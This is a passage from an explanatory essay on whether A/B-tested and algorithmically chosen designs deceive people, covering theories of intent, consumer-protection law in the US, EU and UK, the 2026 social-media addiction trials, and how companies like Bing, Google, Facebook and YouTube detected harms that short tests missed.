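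Under one definition of intent, by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees it and benefits from it. A bandit algorithm arguably meets these conditions for clicks, because it has several headlines to choose from, counts the clicks and estimates how many each headline will get. It doesn't meet them for false beliefs, because it has no data on what readers believe.

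Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) began as a defense of a similar idea, which its author abandoned after reading arguments for the functional account.

### Four test cases

Here are four invented cases in which the accounts can be compared.

- "Council votes on Elm Street pool" wins a test by luck, and a few readers wrongly assume that the pool is closing.
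- "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" wins because readers misunderstand it, and nobody at the newspaper realizes this.
- A designer adds a countdown timer to a shop's website, having been told that a sale ends on Sunday. The managers then renew the sale every week, and the timer starts again.
- A gym's website says "Join for $5", which is the price of the first week. After that, membership costs $40 a month. The copywriter knows the terms but never hears from customers. The support staff know that many customers expected to pay $5 a month, but not what the page said. The analyst knows only that this page sells the most memberships.

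| Case | Is it intentional deception? | Is it functional deception? | Is it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky vague headline | No | No | Yes, if nobody cared what readers would believe |
| Misunderstood headline | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody cared what readers would believe |
| Countdown timer | Not by the designer | Yes, once the shop keeps it because it misleads | Perhaps by the managers |
| Gym | Only if a firm can have its own intentions | Yes, if the confusion explains the sales | Yes, if nobody tried to find out what customers thought |

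The two headlines show how the functional and carelessness accounts differ. Only the second headline succeeded because it misled readers, so only the second is functionally deceptive. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the test gave the newspaper an incentive to mislead only in the second case. But an editor who ignores what readers believe is equally careless in both cases, since she doesn't know which headline won by luck.

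The timer is harder to classify because an accurate timer also sells things by making shoppers believe that a sale is about to end. That belief is true during the timer's first week. When the managers first renew the sale, the timer becomes wrong by mistake, like the monkey's false alarm. If the shop then tests the page with and without the timer, and keeps the timer because shoppers believe the false deadline, the timer becomes functionally deceptive even though the designer has done nothing new.

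### What do designers intend?

Researchers don't know how often designers mislead people by mistake. *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns* (Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää) examined four of the most cited papers on dark patterns. All four describe designers who mislead users deliberately, and two also say that designers may do so unknowingly. Researchers often make claims about designers' intent without evidence. For example, the organizers of one academic workshop wrote that dark patterns are "generally defined" as intentional and cited three studies, none of which investigated what designers intended.

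In the few studies that have asked designers about their motives, some said they had given in to pressure from clients or managers. Others said they had been trying to make a product easier to use, or hadn't understood how their designs would affect people. Designers have an obvious reason to give innocent explanations, so these studies may understate how often the deception is intentional.

Deception under pressure from a client is still intentional, because the designer knows what she is doing, but the client shares the blame. Havinen and colleagues point out that papers rarely explain whether "designer" means one person, a team or everyone responsible for a product. They suggest that definitions could refer to the intent of the business, as a California privacy law does, but warn that this would make it harder to plan remedies such as training.

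### Can a firm intend what none of its staff intend?

At the gym, nobody knows both what the page says and what customers believe. Some people would say that if no employee meant to mislead customers, the gym didn't either, because only people have intentions and a "firm's intention" is shorthand for what its staff intend.

The main argument against this view is that firms make decisions through procedures, which can produce a position that no member holds. Suppose that a second gym has a similar page, and three managers there vote on it:

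| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do many customers misread the price? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would a clearer page sell less? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should we always use the page that sells best? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the minutes, customers misread the price, a clearer page would sell less, and the gym will use whichever page sells best. Together, these amount to knowingly keeping a misleading page. But Ana opposed the rule of using the best-selling page, Ben thought the rule would allow a clearer page, and Carla thought few customers were confused. Philosophers call this kind of result a discursive dilemma. If the gym acts on these minutes, there is a good case that it knowingly misleads customers, although none of its managers individually chose to.

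The first gym has no such minutes. Nobody has combined what the copywriter knows with what the support staff know, so it is much less plausible that the gym as a whole knows it is misleading people. Its response if someone put the facts together would be more revealing. If it promptly rewrote the page, it had only been ignorant, but if it kept the page, it would be choosing to mislead people from then on. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar test for software, in which one changes what a system's actions lead to and sees whether its behavior changes.

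A firm and its managers can both be at fault, so blaming the firm doesn't have to let its managers off. Someone at the gym decided that the analyst would see sales figures and not complaints. If that person did this so that nobody would discover the confusion, they intended to keep customers misled, even if they never saw the page. If the problem didn't occur to them, they may have been careless. Critics may also worry that blaming the firm makes shareholders pay for something they knew nothing about.

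### Which disagreements affect blame?

Whether the misunderstood Elm Street headline "deceives" readers or only "misleads" them is largely a verbal question. Both sides can agree that readers were wrong, that nobody intended this, that the mistake brought in clicks, and that the newspaper should correct the headline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates questions about what deception is from questions about whether it is wrong. The functional account answers only questions about what deception is. Nobody blames an orchid for deceiving its pollinators, and showing that a headline survives because it misleads people doesn't show that anyone at the newspaper did anything wrong.

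Whether carelessness is a fault in its own right matters more. If it is, the newspaper is already to blame when it publishes the winning headline without considering what readers will believe. If only intentional deception is wrong, nobody is to blame until an editor notices that the headline misleads readers and leaves it up. Even then, the editor counts as a deceiver only if oblique intention (knowing that readers will be misled, without aiming to mislead them) is enough.

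Whether firms can have intentions matters most when knowledge is scattered among employees. If firms can't, a customer who joined the gym by mistake can blame individual employees for carelessness, but each of them may have done a reasonable job with the information they had. The fault would then lie with whoever divided up the work, and if that person also acted reasonably, there may be nobody to blame.

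## Does the law require proof of intent?

American, European and British regulators can usually prove that a company misled consumers without proving that anyone meant to. What the company knew matters more when a regulator seeks fines or wants to hold a manager personally liable, or when a customer sues for fraud.

These laws cover trade, so they wouldn't normally apply to a news headline like the one about Elm Street. They would apply to the gym whose website says "Join for $5". The copywriter there knew the terms and the support staff knew that customers misread the price, but nobody knew both.

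### Deception in American law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This test does not depend on what the company intended. If a reasonable visitor would wrongly conclude that the gym charges $5 a month, the page is deceptive even if it won an A/B test and no employee understood why. Willis notes that legislators left intent out of most such laws partly because it is hard to prove even when it exists.

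The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) also covers online subscriptions. A company that sells an automatically renewing subscription must clearly disclose the terms before it takes billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A judge can check the first requirement by looking at the screens in order, as the judge in the Amazon case did.

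The company's state of mind matters more for some remedies than for others:

| What someone wants from the company | What they must show about its state of mind |
|---|---|
| An order to stop a deceptive practice | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking ROSCA or an FTC rule | Nothing |
| Refunds for other deceptive practices | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
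| Civil penalties for breaking ROSCA or an FTC rule | It knew the practice was unlawful, or the circumstances imply that it knew |
| Civil penalties for breaking an FTC order | Nothing |
| Damages for fraud | It knew a claim was false, or was reckless about it, and meant people to rely on it |

If a bandit algorithm selects a misleading offer and nobody at the company notices, the FTC can make the company stop but may be unable to recover any money. The agency used to get refunds more easily by going straight to court, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section of the law the agency had relied on didn't authorize refunds.

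A company already under an FTC order has less protection. After Credit Karma agreed to stop making false claims of pre-approval, any later violation could have cost it up to $46,517, even if its software had picked the wording without anyone's knowledge.

Managers can be personally liable too. The FTC can get an order against a manager who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To make the manager pay, it generally has to show that the manager knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. Deliberate avoidance could include keeping customers' complaints away from the analyst so that nobody would learn why a page sold so well.

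Willis writes that most state laws don't require an intent to mislead, but some require knowledge for particular claims. Colorado's ban on false statements about a product's characteristics applies when the seller makes them knowingly or recklessly. In New Jersey, a seller can break the consumer fraud law by making a false statement in good faith, but is liable for leaving something out only if it did so knowingly. That difference matters for A/B tests because a variant can win by omitting a fact that would have put people off.

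### California's privacy rules

California's privacy law deals most directly with companies that learn about a misleading design after adopting it. Under it, consent obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count. The law defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on people's autonomy, decisions or choices.

Regulations that the state's privacy agency adopted in 2023 treat intent as a relevant but not decisive factor in whether an interface is a dark pattern. An interface that nobody designed to impair people's choices may still be a dark pattern if the business knows it has that effect and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business.

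Suppose a company tests two screens that ask website visitors for permission to sell their data, and keeps the one on which 90 percent agree instead of 60 percent. Its designers thought that screen was merely tidier. If it won because people couldn't find the "no" button, their agreement may be invalid from the start, even though the designers didn't intend to mislead anyone. The company's legal position gets worse if it knowingly keeps the screen after a user complains, or if it avoids asking users what they understood.

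The rules apply only to choices about personal data, so they wouldn't help someone who misread the gym's price.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's main law on misleading sales practices is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, even if every statement in it is correct. Courts or authorities in member states must be able to stop such practices without proof of "intention or negligence".

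In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice heard a case about an Austrian travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as available only through it. The agency had contracts guaranteeing this and didn't know that the hotels had broken them. The court ruled that a claim likely to deceive consumers is misleading even if the trader took proper care. By the same reasoning, a false claim that wins an A/B test would be misleading if it's likely to deceive consumers, even if nobody intended it to.

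One item on the directive's list of banned practices does mention a purpose. It prohibits falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". A shop whose countdown timer restarted by mistake could argue that it had no such purpose, though the timer could still break the general rule against misleading consumers.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, describes dark patterns as impairing choices "either on purpose or in effect". Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

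In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One was the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully checking who they were. Under the Act, the Commission can fine the largest platforms only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a platform that could not reasonably have known its design was misleading people would not be fined for it.

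The EU's AI Act has a narrower ban, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behavior. The techniques must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

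The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "effect" seems not to. According to recital 29, the provider need not have intended the harm. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing it to. But most misleading offers that win A/B tests wouldn't cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

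The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so for now the older laws apply.

In the UK, the consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules derived from the EU directive in April 2025. The test for a misleading practice still doesn't require intent. Sellers must also include compulsory fees in the price they first advertise. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

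Misleading consumers can also be a crime in the UK. The prosecution usually doesn't have to prove intent, but a company has a defense if the breach came from something like a mistake or accident and it had taken all reasonable precautions. A company that published winning variants without checking them would find it hard to show that it had taken those precautions.

### What can test records prove?

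An investigator can use a company's test records to work out whether a design misled people and what the company knew. In the Credit Karma case, the FTC argued from click results that "pre-approved" had made approval sound certain to users and that Credit Karma knew it.

Clicks alone couldn't establish that, but the FTC had better evidence in the company's training materials for customer service staff. One example of a common problem in these materials was a customer asking how he could have been declined for a pre-approved card. The question shows what the customer had believed, and its inclusion shows that the company knew about the misunderstanding.

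A complaint like the one in the training materials can be much stronger evidence that a phrase misleads people than the phrase's win in an A/B test. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator starts by thinking there is an even chance that the phrase misleads. If misleading phrases win such tests 80 percent of the time and accurate phrases 50 percent, the win raises the chance to only 62 percent. If such complaints are ten times as likely when a phrase misleads as when it is accurate, adding one raises the chance to 94 percent.

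Other test records are more informative than click rates. StubHub's data showed shoppers leaving when they reached the full price, which suggests that they had expected a lower one. If records show that a company tried a clearer screen and dropped it, as the FTC alleged Amazon did, then the company had an alternative and knew what it would cost in sales. But the gym would have a good defense if its records showed that it had asked new members what they expected to pay and 97 percent had answered correctly.

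The FTC's order required Credit Karma to preserve records of its A/B tests, surveys, focus groups, interviews and usability studies, as well as eye-tracking and recordings of people using its website. These records would let a later investigator compare the screens that won the tests with those that lost. But the order applied only to Credit Karma, and the requirement to preserve research did not oblige the company to do any.

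Using test records as evidence may also discourage companies from investigating whether customers are misled. A company that asks customers what they understood creates a record that a regulator could use against it, while one that counts only clicks can claim it did not know customers were misled. California's rule on deliberate ignorance reduces this incentive, at least for privacy choices.

### Why are automated variants hard to prosecute?

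Willis argues that technology threatens to make deception immune from the laws that prohibit it. Although regulators rarely have to prove intent, they often rely on emails or testimony that reveal it, because these are persuasive in court. If software chose the misleading version, such evidence may not exist.

The other ways of proving deception depend on identifying what the customer saw. A judge can read an advertisement and decide how a reasonable person would understand it. An expert can show it to a group of consumers and study their reactions. The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment that measures how many people the advertisement deceives.

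All of these are harder when software tailors each version to a small group and shows it when its members are most likely to respond. Suppose the gym's software shows "Join for $5" mainly to people who have just searched for diets late at night. Participants in an experiment the following spring will be different people in a different mood, so they may read the page more carefully.

There may also be too many versions to test. If the gym has 5,000 and each needs 300 participants, testing them all would take 1.5 million people. A random sample of 100 versions would still take 30,000 people. Willis thinks even a representative sample would be impractical. That may be too pessimistic when a company has kept good records, because investigators could focus on the versions customers saw most often. But they would still have trouble finding participants who resembled those customers.

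She proposes two ways for courts to deal with this under existing law. Both start from what customers believed, so nobody has to identify the screen that misled them.

Under her first proposal, if customers have false beliefs about something important in a transaction, courts would presume that the business that profits caused those beliefs. Suppose 30 percent of the gym's new members say in a survey that they expected to pay $5 a month. The gym would have to show that the mistake came from somewhere else, such as a newspaper article with the wrong price.

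Under the second, courts would treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair in itself, so the gym could be liable even if the newspaper caused the mistake. The current test for unfairness, quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Staff Report Details Rise in Dark Patterns*, requires substantial injury that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The gym would argue that members could have avoided the injury by reading the terms.

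Both proposals would give companies a reason to check what customers believe before adopting a winning variant. Customers' accurate understanding would become a guardrail metric, so software could maximize profit only among versions that passed. This would help most with unnoticed selection, where nobody currently has a reason to check.

However, some people misunderstand even a clear page. If 12 percent of members would expect to pay $5 whatever the gym wrote, the page accounts for only 18 of the 30 percentage points. Careless reading might not count as a separate source under the first proposal, and wouldn't help the gym under the second. To be fair to companies, courts would need to set a tolerable level of confusion or compare the page with a clear alternative.

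### Would stricter rules punish accidents?

Hurwitz is more worried about punishing companies for honest mistakes. He compares some apparent dark patterns to what Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", failures that are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system. A website designed for desktop computers may be awkward on a phone in a way that looks like a deliberate trick. Default settings chosen for a product's first users may not suit later ones.

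People's reactions are also hard to predict. A British government team tested several messages encouraging people to register as organ donors, and one that included a photograph led to fewer registrations. This supports Hurwitz's view that designers often don't know what their designs will do. But the team found this out by running a randomized trial. A company that tests its screens has less excuse for not knowing their effects, though it learns only about the effects it measures.

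Hurwitz accepts that some deception is inexcusable. He says a firm does not act by accident when it programs its system to give users information it knows is false. But he worries that broad rules would complicate design and burden small firms in particular. Some firms might stop serving vulnerable customers to avoid the cost of complying. If new rules prove necessary, he prefers narrow ones, such as a ban on fraudulent information around the time of purchase.

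He prefers to rely on competition where it works, and points out that Google banned advertisers who used "pop-under" ads and that browsers let people block pop-up windows. Users could see those nuisances, but competition is less likely to correct a false belief that customers don't know they hold, and in StubHub's market it rewarded hidden fees.

Hurwitz prefers to rely on existing law, which already allows companies to be held liable for accidental deception because Section 5 doesn't require intent. His argument for caution is stronger against Willis's second proposal, which would hold a company responsible for confusion it didn't cause.

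*Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues, 2025) agrees with critics that the legal idea of a dark pattern needs a clearer threshold. It argues that the core wrong is self-dealing, meaning a company using its control over a design to benefit itself at the expense of people who are vulnerable to it. It proposes adapting legal rules that already forbid self-dealing elsewhere. It also objects that the law concentrates on individual choices and overlooks small harms that add up. A screen that costs 10 million users $2 each takes $20 million in total, but few of them would bother to complain.

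Their approach would distinguish a screen that merely confuses people from one that confuses them to the company's advantage. A/B tests are good at producing the second kind, because a version that confuses people at the company's expense will usually lose. It is less clear how the idea of "wrongful" self-dealing should apply when nobody at the company knew the screen was confusing. Trust law, which forbids self-dealing, can hold a trustee liable for it even if he acted in good faith. If courts took the same approach here, they could find a company disloyal even if it never noticed that its tests had selected such a screen. If they instead required the company to know that it was exploiting its users, it would be disloyal only if it intended to deceive them or knowingly kept a screen that did.

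### The trials over addictive design

In 2026, American juries began to decide whether social media companies were liable for designs that kept young people on their apps. In the first case to reach trial in California, the jury decided claims of negligence and failure to warn, and it didn't have to find that the companies meant to cause addiction or harm.

A woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube, saying that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this damaged her mental health. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2026) refused Meta's request to end the case before trial. The claims against Meta were negligence and negligent failure to warn. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) describes the case as applying the old legal duty to act reasonably to the design of technology platforms.

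The jury reached its verdict on March 25. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors answered yes to each of these questions, here paraphrased:

- Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and was this a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
- Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors using it in a foreseeable way?
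- Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users wouldn't realize the danger?
- Did it fail to give an adequate warning that a reasonable platform would have given, and was this failure a substantial factor in harming her?

The Los Angeles Superior Court's form for YouTube had the same questions and answers. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors found the companies were aware of possible harm to minors. But the wording "know or should reasonably have known" let jurors answer yes without deciding that either company actually knew.

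A company may be liable for negligence if its A/B tests select a harmful design and a reasonable company would have looked for the harm, even if the company itself never looked. This standard resembles the carelessness account of manipulation, but a court also requires proof that the carelessness caused an injury.

State of mind mattered more for punitive damages. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages, jurors found "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", but they didn't have to say which. Under California law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the finding requires more than negligence but doesn't require that the companies wanted to hurt anyone.

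The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The verdict wasn't unanimous. The companies had argued that K.G.M.'s problems came mainly from her family history and her difficulties at home and school.

In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied the companies' request for a new trial. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she ruled that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' own design choices, and noted that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content. Both companies said they would appeal.

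Her reasoning helps people who say they were harmed by features such as endless scrolling. It helps someone misled by a false post that a ranking model promoted less, because that person's complaint would depend on what the post said.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought a case against Meta that was partly about deception, and the trial opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18. According to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026), the states alleged that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to minors, knew the dangers and publicly played them down. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta's lawyer replied that the states had taken evidence out of context and that the company had made real efforts to reduce the risks.

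Meta settled eight days later, so that trial produced no verdict on what the company knew. The settlement was for $17 billion with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). By October, it covered 52 attorneys general and was worth more than $18 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers.

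Two New Mexico cases against Meta reached verdicts. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. CBS News reports that the penalty was for violating state child exploitation laws, while Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* says it was for misleading users about how safe Meta's platforms were for children. The Straits Times later put the combined penalty at $942 million. New Mexico's consumer protection law allows civil penalties only for willful violations, so any part of the total imposed under that law required more than an honest mistake.

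The other New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived Facebook users about the privacy of their data and how it dealt with hate speech. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October, and the company plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). That case was about what Meta told users, so it doesn't establish that a company is liable for false posts that its ranking software promotes.

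## How did organizations notice, and what did they change?

Customers, reporters and regulators exposed most of the misleading designs that ended up in court. Some companies have also found from their own data that a design that won a test was harmful, usually long after the test ended.

### Why does a short test miss lost trust?

In the Elm Street example, the newspaper compared two headlines for an hour and then showed everyone the winner. A parent who found out the next day that the council had only ordered a study might visit the site less often, but the test had already ended. The newspaper couldn't easily detect the loss later either, because all its readers now see the winning headlines, which leaves no comparison group, and a slow decline in visits could have many other causes.

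Real tests usually run longer, but often not long enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms said tests typically last between three days and three months. They also said that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on how many people visit each day. If the effect builds along a smooth curve, it will have reached only about 15 percent of its final size after one week and 28 percent after two.

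### How can a company notice later?

A long-run holdout is a group of users who see none of the changes a company is testing, and it provides the comparison group that the newspaper lacked. Facebook's testing platform has one, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, so Facebook can measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", but kept the old ranking for a holdout group. After three weeks, people with the new ranking were watching 0.5 percent less. After three months, they were watching more than the holdout group. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes these results from a YouTube executive's account. A company that stopped the test after three weeks and looked only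 at watch time would have restored the old ranking.

Surveys can reveal a problem sooner because they measure things that clicks don't. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis in 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, got more "bad" answers than average and fewer "good" ones.

Complaints come only from people who have realized that something is wrong. Users could see what was wrong with Google's 2020 ad labels, and their complaints led Google to withdraw them, but people who joined Amazon Prime by accident had no reason to complain until they noticed the charge. Complaint counts are more useful if the company records which version each customer saw, because it can then compare complaint rates between versions, just as it compares clicks.

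Staff can also review the most popular content directly. In 2019 Facebook examined the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. People outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, mostly by reposting other people's successful content. Many followers presumably didn't know this. Engagement figures alone would not have exposed it, since the pages were doing very well. A review helps only if the company acts on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update after some of its testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, and soon withdrew the update.

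### The fault that improved Bing's numbers

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by over 30 percent. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison.

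A fault made Bing's search results worse, though it probably deceived few people, since bad results are easy to recognize. Judged by the executives' two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, the fault looked like a great success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these measures were a good guide in short experiments, Bing would make its results worse on purpose.

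They traced the problem to the way the number of queries breaks down:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. But if people then lose patience and cut back to 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, leaving Bing with fewer queries than it started with.

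Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments, on the theory that satisfied people come back. A later experiment supports this. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This slow decline is a problem for short tests, because sessions per user might barely change before the test ends.

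The new measure can also reward useless answers, because a user who gets one and tries again two hours later adds a session. It may not fall when users believe false answers, since they have no reason to come back less often.

### Google's study of ignored ads

People who see a lot of poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite, when good ads make people more willing to click, "ads sightedness". Both are difficult to measure because the effects are small. If Google showed one group extra ads for three months and the gap in clicks between that group and other users changed, the cause could be learning, Christmas shopping, or an update to another part of the system.

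*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways around this. The first is to show both groups the same ads once the three months are over. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what the groups learned earlier. If the group that had seen extra ads now clicks 5 percent less on identical pages, it has become 5 percent more blind to ads.

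The second method gives Google an answer every day instead of only at the end. Each morning, the software picks a new set of people who normally see the usual ads and shows them the extra ads for that day only. It compares them with people who have been seeing the extra ads for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so the difference between them reflects long exposure.

When Google used this method on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level in each case, at roughly the same rate. The new level depended on the quality of the ads, which *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines by how relevant an ad is and how good the page it links to is. So an ad that promised more than its page delivered could make people less likely to click on other companies' ads later.

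Extra ads can raise revenue in a short test and still lose money in the long run. In *Focus on the Long-term*, glinden (2022) notes that a company that shows more ads has to include worse ones, which lowers the average quality. Suppose the extra ads raise revenue by 6 percent at first, but people eventually become 8 percent less likely to click on any ad. Revenue is then 1.06 × 0.92, or about 0.975 of its original level, a loss of about 2.5 percent.

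In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for each ad's long-term effect on users, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though that is Google's own account.

The researchers used their findings to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short tests. It rewards ads that leave people satisfied, so it would penalize ads for a disappointing product but not necessarily ads with a false claim that people go on believing. It also left out interface changes, which the researchers found much harder to model, so it had not been shown to work for a change like the 2020 ad label.

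### Facebook's test of fewer notifications

Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent some users only the relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than users who got every notification. The workshop paper doesn't give the size of either effect.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a person who gets every notification opens three a day, while a person who gets only the relevant ones opens two. But 5 percent of the first group get fed up each month and turn notifications off for good, compared with 1 percent of the second:

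| Time since the change | Average opened per day, all notifications | Average opened per day, relevant ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The filtered version takes the lead after about ten months. A typical test would have ended long before then.

An irrelevant notification isn't always misleading. "You have a new notification" may make people think a friend has written to them, but they may also know it is probably a stranger's birthday. The Facebook result doesn't distinguish between these cases. Persistent reminders also don't always backfire. Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting inside. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first, and the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent.

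Meta has since tried to make its software account for the slower effects. According to its page on the Facebook Notifications AI system, the system's predictions include how likely a person is to turn off push notifications. On Instagram, Meta (2022) began to choose notifications that would change what a person did, instead of those with the highest predicted click-through rate. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Ranking by past engagement also meant that someone who often opened notifications about stories might get no other kind. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that weighs variety against predicted engagement.

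### Changing the metric: YouTube's watch time

In its early years YouTube ranked videos by clicks. Uploaders learned to write titles and choose preview images that promised something the video didn't contain, and the ranking counted each click as a success even if the viewer was disappointed. In 2012 YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell in the short term but that more people kept using the site in the long term. That is encouraging, but much else about YouTube was changing at the same time, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the company had a comparison group.

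Ranking videos by watch time penalizes a title that viewers see through in ten seconds, but it favors anything that holds their attention, including a conspiracy theory that they find convincing for an hour. It also can't separate videos that people find interesting from those they just find hard to stop watching. YouTube later penalized tabloid-style videos and, in 2019, limited "borderline" ones, because people were willing to watch both and watch time alone didn't filter them out.

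YouTube also started asking viewers what they thought of particular videos. Few people answer, so the company trained software to predict what everyone else would have said. By 2019 it was using these predictions in its rankings.

### Penalizing clickbait on Facebook

Facebook kept engagement as its main signal but began penalizing clickbait in August 2014, after most users in a survey said they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to click. At first, it showed a link to fewer people if users clicked on it and came straight back, or clicked without liking or discussing it. Like Upworthy's attention minutes, this penalty would miss the worried parents who read the whole Elm Street story.

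Facebook knew by 2014 that its ranking rewarded headlines in which publishers withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. In 2016 it began to penalize such headlines based on their wording. Staff reviewed tens of thousands of headlines and marked the ones that did either, and the company trained software to recognize similar phrases, much as a spam filter does. In 2017 it began to look for withholding and exaggeration separately and to judge individual posts as well as whole sites.

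The best evidence that the penalties worked comes from a holdout experiment in which Facebook randomly gave some users a feed without several of its quality measures. Removing the penalties for clickbait and "ads farms" (low-quality sites built to show ads) made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

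A second comparison comes from the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, in which the share of posts people saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The chronological feeds removed the quality penalties along with the rest of the ranking, so the loss of the clickbait penalty explains at most part of the increase. Neither comparison measured whether users held fewer false beliefs.

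Publishers had an incentive to find wording that the software didn't recognize. The headline "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" has none of the usual clickbait phrases, and software that checks only headlines can't detect that the council voted for a study. Some publishers switched from baiting clicks to baiting reactions, with posts such as "Like this if you love your mother". Facebook started demoting such posts in December 2017, weeks before its 2018 ranking change gave comments more weight.

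### Guardrails and questions to users

Bing has an automatic alert for experiments in which revenue looks too high. In the later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes how a change to ad titles triggered it. Such alerts usually mean that the software has counted revenue twice or that the page shows only ads, but this time the 12 percent gain was real. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period and found no significant harm to its main measures of user experience. An alert like this is also useful against misleading winners, because it prompts someone to ask why a version won.

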